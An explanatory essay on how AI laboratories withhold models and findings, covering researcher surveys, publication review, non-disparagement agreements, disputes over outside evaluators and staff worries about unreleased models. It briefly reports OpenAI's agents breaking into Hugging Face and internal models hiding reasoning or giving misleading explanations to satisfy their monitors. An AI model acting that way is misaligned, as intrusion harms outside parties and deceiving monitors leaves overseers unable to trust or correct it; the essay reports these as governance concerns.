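In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers about AI systems that could do AI research. Seven worked at a leading laboratory, four had left one and nine were academics. Twenty gave a clear answer on whether laboratories would release such systems. Ten expected laboratories to keep them for internal use, four expected a public release, and six thought it would depend on things like the company's culture or government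 intervention. (The abstract gives a higher figure: 17 of the 25 expected laboratories to increasingly reserve advanced systems for internal use. The counts may differ because some people expected laboratories to sell a weaker version and keep the best one.)

Interviewees most often expected secrecy because a laboratory would help its competitors by selling them a system that speeds up research, a reason given in 12 interviews. Computing power came up in ten interviews. One former laboratory researcher thought $100,000 of computing might replace $1 million of researchers' salaries, in which case a laboratory would gain more by using the model than by renting it out.

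Ten interviews also included the opposite argument, that laboratories need money. A start-up founder said laboratories have to raise another $20 billion every year and must show investors growing revenue. Field and colleagues report the related idea that a laboratory inside a large technology company may find it easier than a small company or a nonprofit to keep a model internal. A nonprofit with no other way to pay for computing has to sell its best model, which rivals can then study and distil.

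If the ten who expected secrecy are right, rivals may take longer to catch up than they did with GPT-3 and o1. They matched those models partly because OpenAI had shown publicly what the models could do. But a laboratory that uses a model only for its own research can hide the model's abilities as well as the method used to build it.

A case from 2026 partly fits this expectation. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic's staff relied heavily on "Model 2" for programming and generating data, and the company had no plans to release it. But Anthropic told the public that the model existed and said it routinely trains exploratory models that it doesn't intend to release.

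The interviews don't show how common these expectations are among AI researchers generally. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and ten of them came through professional contacts or other participants' recommendations. Claude, Anthropic's model, sorted the answers into the categories above. The reasons people gave are more useful than the exact proportions.

### Should someone review a paper first?

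For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues wrote to 3,030 researchers who had published at two leading conferences, and 524 (17%) answered at least some questions. Of these, 59% supported review before publication for work with some chance of harmful effects. But 84% said researchers should always share a high-level description of their methods, while 22% said they should always share the trained model.

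The respondents answered in September and October 2019, while OpenAI was still holding back the full GPT-2. Many seem to have favoured roughly OpenAI's approach of publishing the idea and thinking carefully before releasing the weights. They also placed OpenAI in the same relatively trusted group as Google and Microsoft, so nonprofit control doesn't seem to have set it apart.

These answers predate ChatGPT, and opinions may have changed since. *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025) describes a more recent survey, but it covers whether conferences should publish reviews and rejected papers, not whether researchers should withhold dangerous work.

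Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues recommend in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* that laboratories form review boards from their safety and security teams and store withheld findings in private, time-stamped files. The time stamps could let researchers prove later that they were first, which would remove one reason to publish at once. Wasil and colleagues favour caution partly because a laboratory can publish later but can't take back a paper it has published. They acknowledge that secrecy may keep information from outsiders who could find flaws. A board of employees might also be tempted to present commercial secrecy as caution.

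Research that serves both safety and capabilities is especially hard to review. Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan discussed one example, mechanistic interpretability, in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* (2023). This field studies how neural networks work inside. Publishing the research lets more people check and extend the findings, which might eventually help them detect a model that deceives its users. But understanding why a network works may also help people build a better one.

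There was already a possible case of published research spreading capabilities insights. Anthropic's researchers had described "induction heads", parts of a model that detect a repeated sequence and predict that it will continue as it did before. In late 2022 a team mostly at Stanford used tests of this ability to design H3, an alternative to the Transformer. H3 did not replace the Transformer, but later designs built on it. The team might have found suitable tests without Anthropic's work.

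Hobbhahn and Chan concluded that there was no general answer to whether to publish interpretability research, and that researchers should weigh how much a particular finding would help safety against how much it would help capabilities. One commenter replied that interpretability needs no more caution than any other subject, so researchers should hold back a paper only if they have a specific reason to think it would make models more capable. Other researchers have suggested sharing sensitive findings only within trusted groups. This would preserve some outside checking, but it fails if one member shares the findings outside the group or changes employer.

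### What insiders know

In 2026, a safety researcher who often talks to laboratory staff guessed that access to one company's secrets would help his work about as much as getting public information and gossip two and a half months early. The laboratory staff he asked typically gave a similar answer.

He thought the most important secrets concerned how companies train their models to behave well. He considered early knowledge of new models less important, because competition pushes companies to release them soon after training. He ranked new designs and algorithms last.

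His estimate is similar to the few months that rivals took to match o1, but he asked what would help him understand AI's risks, whereas a competitor wants to build a better model. A cheaper training method could be worth billions to the competitor but would barely help him understand those risks. Someone also replied that an employee learns more by running experiments and questioning colleagues than an outsider would by reading the same files.

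The gap can also be much longer than two and a half months. A project that led to o1 existed by November 2023, about ten months before OpenAI released the model. He expected the gap to grow if one company's AI started speeding up its research, because a company far ahead would be under less pressure to release anything.

### Withholding bad results

Suppose a laboratory finds a cheaper way to train models and also finds that its chatbot gives dangerous medical advice. Hiding the training method keeps competitors from using it. Publishing the problem with the advice would warn patients and regulators but teach competitors little about building models, so protecting the laboratory's lead can't justify hiding it. Fear of misuse usually can't justify hiding such findings either, unless they would show criminals how to get past a safeguard. In that case the laboratory could publish after fixing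 the fault.

Hiding a bad result can protect a company's sales, share price and standing with politicians. In late 2025, four unnamed people said OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on AI's possible harm to the economy, according to Wired's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. They said this had contributed to at least two departures from its economic research team. One of those who left, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a farewell message that the team was torn between serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*.

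OpenAI replied that it had only expanded the team's scope. Landymore reports in *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth* that soon after Cunningham left, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that the company should still talk about hard subjects but also "build solutions". His message fits either account. Complaints about unpublished research are also hard to judge from outside, because a manager could give the same explanation for rejecting a weak paper as for burying an embarrassing one.

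OpenAI has launched a programme to support independent research on AI's economic effects, according to Republic World's *OpenAI Wants Economists to Study AI's Real Impact on Jobs and Businesses*. Outside economists should find it easier than employees to publish unwelcome results, although those who hope for more funding may still be careful. Laboratories are also hiring prominent economists, and senior researchers can earn up to $925,000 a year, according to Exame's *Empresas de IA estão contratando os melhores economistas do mundo* (2026). Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate who studies AI's economic effects, said he hoped the companies didn't want economists only to promote their views.

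### What a nonprofit board might do

A nonprofit board would probably treat methods and bad results differently. It might withhold a method for fear of what a careless developer would do with it. It would have much less reason to hide evidence that its company's product was harming people, because the public it is supposed to serve needs that evidence and its directors can't keep the revenue that secrecy protects.

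OpenAI's structure weakens both arguments. Most of the Foundation's wealth is in OpenAI shares, so bad news that lowers the share price leaves it with less to give away. The commitment to have directors consider only the mission applies to safety and security decisions. It would probably cover a study of a dangerous model, but might not cover one on job losses.

A board also can't overrule a decision it doesn't know about. If a manager discourages an economist from starting a project, the directors never have a paper to discuss.

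Directors can face pressure too. Fortune (2024) reported that Altman criticised Helen Toner, a member of the nonprofit's board, for co-writing a safety paper that implicitly criticised OpenAI. She had already published it, which an employee might not have been able to do. Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's work on preparing for very advanced AI, wrote when he left in October 2024 that a company could reasonably limit what its staff published, but that OpenAI's limits had become too much for him.

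Researchers at DeepMind, which has no nonprofit parent, also complained that their employer withheld unfavourable results. Nonprofit control therefore doesn't seem to have protected OpenAI's researchers much, although these few complaints can't show which laboratory withholds more.

### What staff may say

From at least 2019 until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise not to criticise it. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. The agreement also barred people who signed it from mentioning that it existed. The practice became public in May 2024 after Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had refused to sign, talked to the news site Vox. Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the threat to people's equity. OpenAI then said it wouldn't take anyone's equity and released most former employees from the promise.

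OpenAI's legal form may have made such agreements more effective. After it created its capped-profit company in 2019, it could offer equity, which a charity without investors cannot give to staff or take away from people who leave. Such a charity could still make severance pay depend on silence.

The agreements make the record of those years less reliable. People who left had a financial reason to keep quiet, so a lack of complaints doesn't mean they were satisfied. Former employees can now speak more freely, but they aren't typical of staff. People who are happy with a laboratory's publication policy have less reason to leave or to write about it, and some who leave join competitors or start campaigning.

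Current employees can sometimes criticise their laboratory in public. Tomek Korbak, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote on social media that he was unhappy with much of what the company did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed him and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, saying they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations, but he denied sharing any of its intellectual property, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

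Zvi reports in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that most people outside OpenAI who discussed the dispute believed the researchers. He also reports that OpenAI said the researchers' misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation, and that it had fired nobody for raising safety concerns. Outsiders don't have the evidence to decide between the two accounts. The three wrote in an open letter that OpenAI's handling of the dismissals might make their former colleagues afraid to speak. That seems likely even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, because employees who don't know exactly what they may say will probably say much less than they are allowed to.

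Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that the researchers also denied being the source for an article about new OpenAI model designs that would be harder to monitor. Such a design could be both valuable and a safety problem, and a laboratory can't fully explain the problem without revealing something about the design.

### The dispute over outside evaluators

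This overlap also causes trouble for outside evaluators, who test a laboratory's models or examine its safety practices. In September 2026 Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and a few days later OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators published, according to two unnamed people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*.

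The companies feared that evaluators working inside their offices would take secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators and forbidding anyone placed at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. Their concern is reasonable, since an evaluator who visited several laboratories could carry know-how between them. But the companies don't need to control evaluators' conclusions about risk to stop them from passing on a training method.

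Anthropic told Reuters that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before could decide what to publish. It reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was asking only to remove confidential information, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could say whether it had removed anything major.

An earlier investigation shows how a laboratory can influence a report without having a veto over it. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI let two safety nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, examine its records. The nonprofits planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits. They had noticed gaps in the data, and OpenAI provided a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit.

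OpenAI removed non-public information from the outside evaluators' report, and the evaluators changed its structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. However, they also said that they had considered the risk of discouraging developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents when deciding what to write and remove. Both evaluator organisations depend on laboratories for access, even though neither has shareholders.

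On 15 October Anthropic announced terms for METR that distinguish more clearly between information about methods and unfavourable findings. Six METR employees received office space and access to internal systems, but not to the design of the models, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks or incidents. It can require narrow redactions, which METR may question publicly without revealing the redacted material. Readers would then at least know that something was missing and that METR thought it mattered.

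Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after its current review. SecureBio may be honest, but it knows that the company it is criticising will decide whether to extend its access.

### Employees who fear their own models

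On 24 November 2026 Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted whether their companies could safely release their most capable internal models. It cited more than two dozen people familiar with the discussions. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, some thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models. They said some internal models hid their reasoning or gave misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them.

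The people interviewed in 2025 mostly expected laboratories to keep models internal to stay ahead of competitors. The employees in the Axios report worried about safety instead, but the lack of a release would look the same to outsiders in either case. A laboratory that withholds a model for safety can also still use it to develop the next one, which may extend its lead. Anthropic's spokesperson acknowledged that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

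IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models* notes that Axios did not name the employees, so readers can't tell how senior they are, how many of them made each claim, or whether they saw the tests themselves or heard about them from colleagues. Two dozen people is a lot of sources for a news story but a small share of the staff at companies with thousands of employees.

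In reply to the report, OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might hold models back even if that put it at a disadvantage. Anthropic also said it had delayed training a recent model to improve security, according to Michael Parekh's *AI: The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It* (2026). These replies make it more believable that staff were seriously debating the risks, but they don't confirm what any particular model did.
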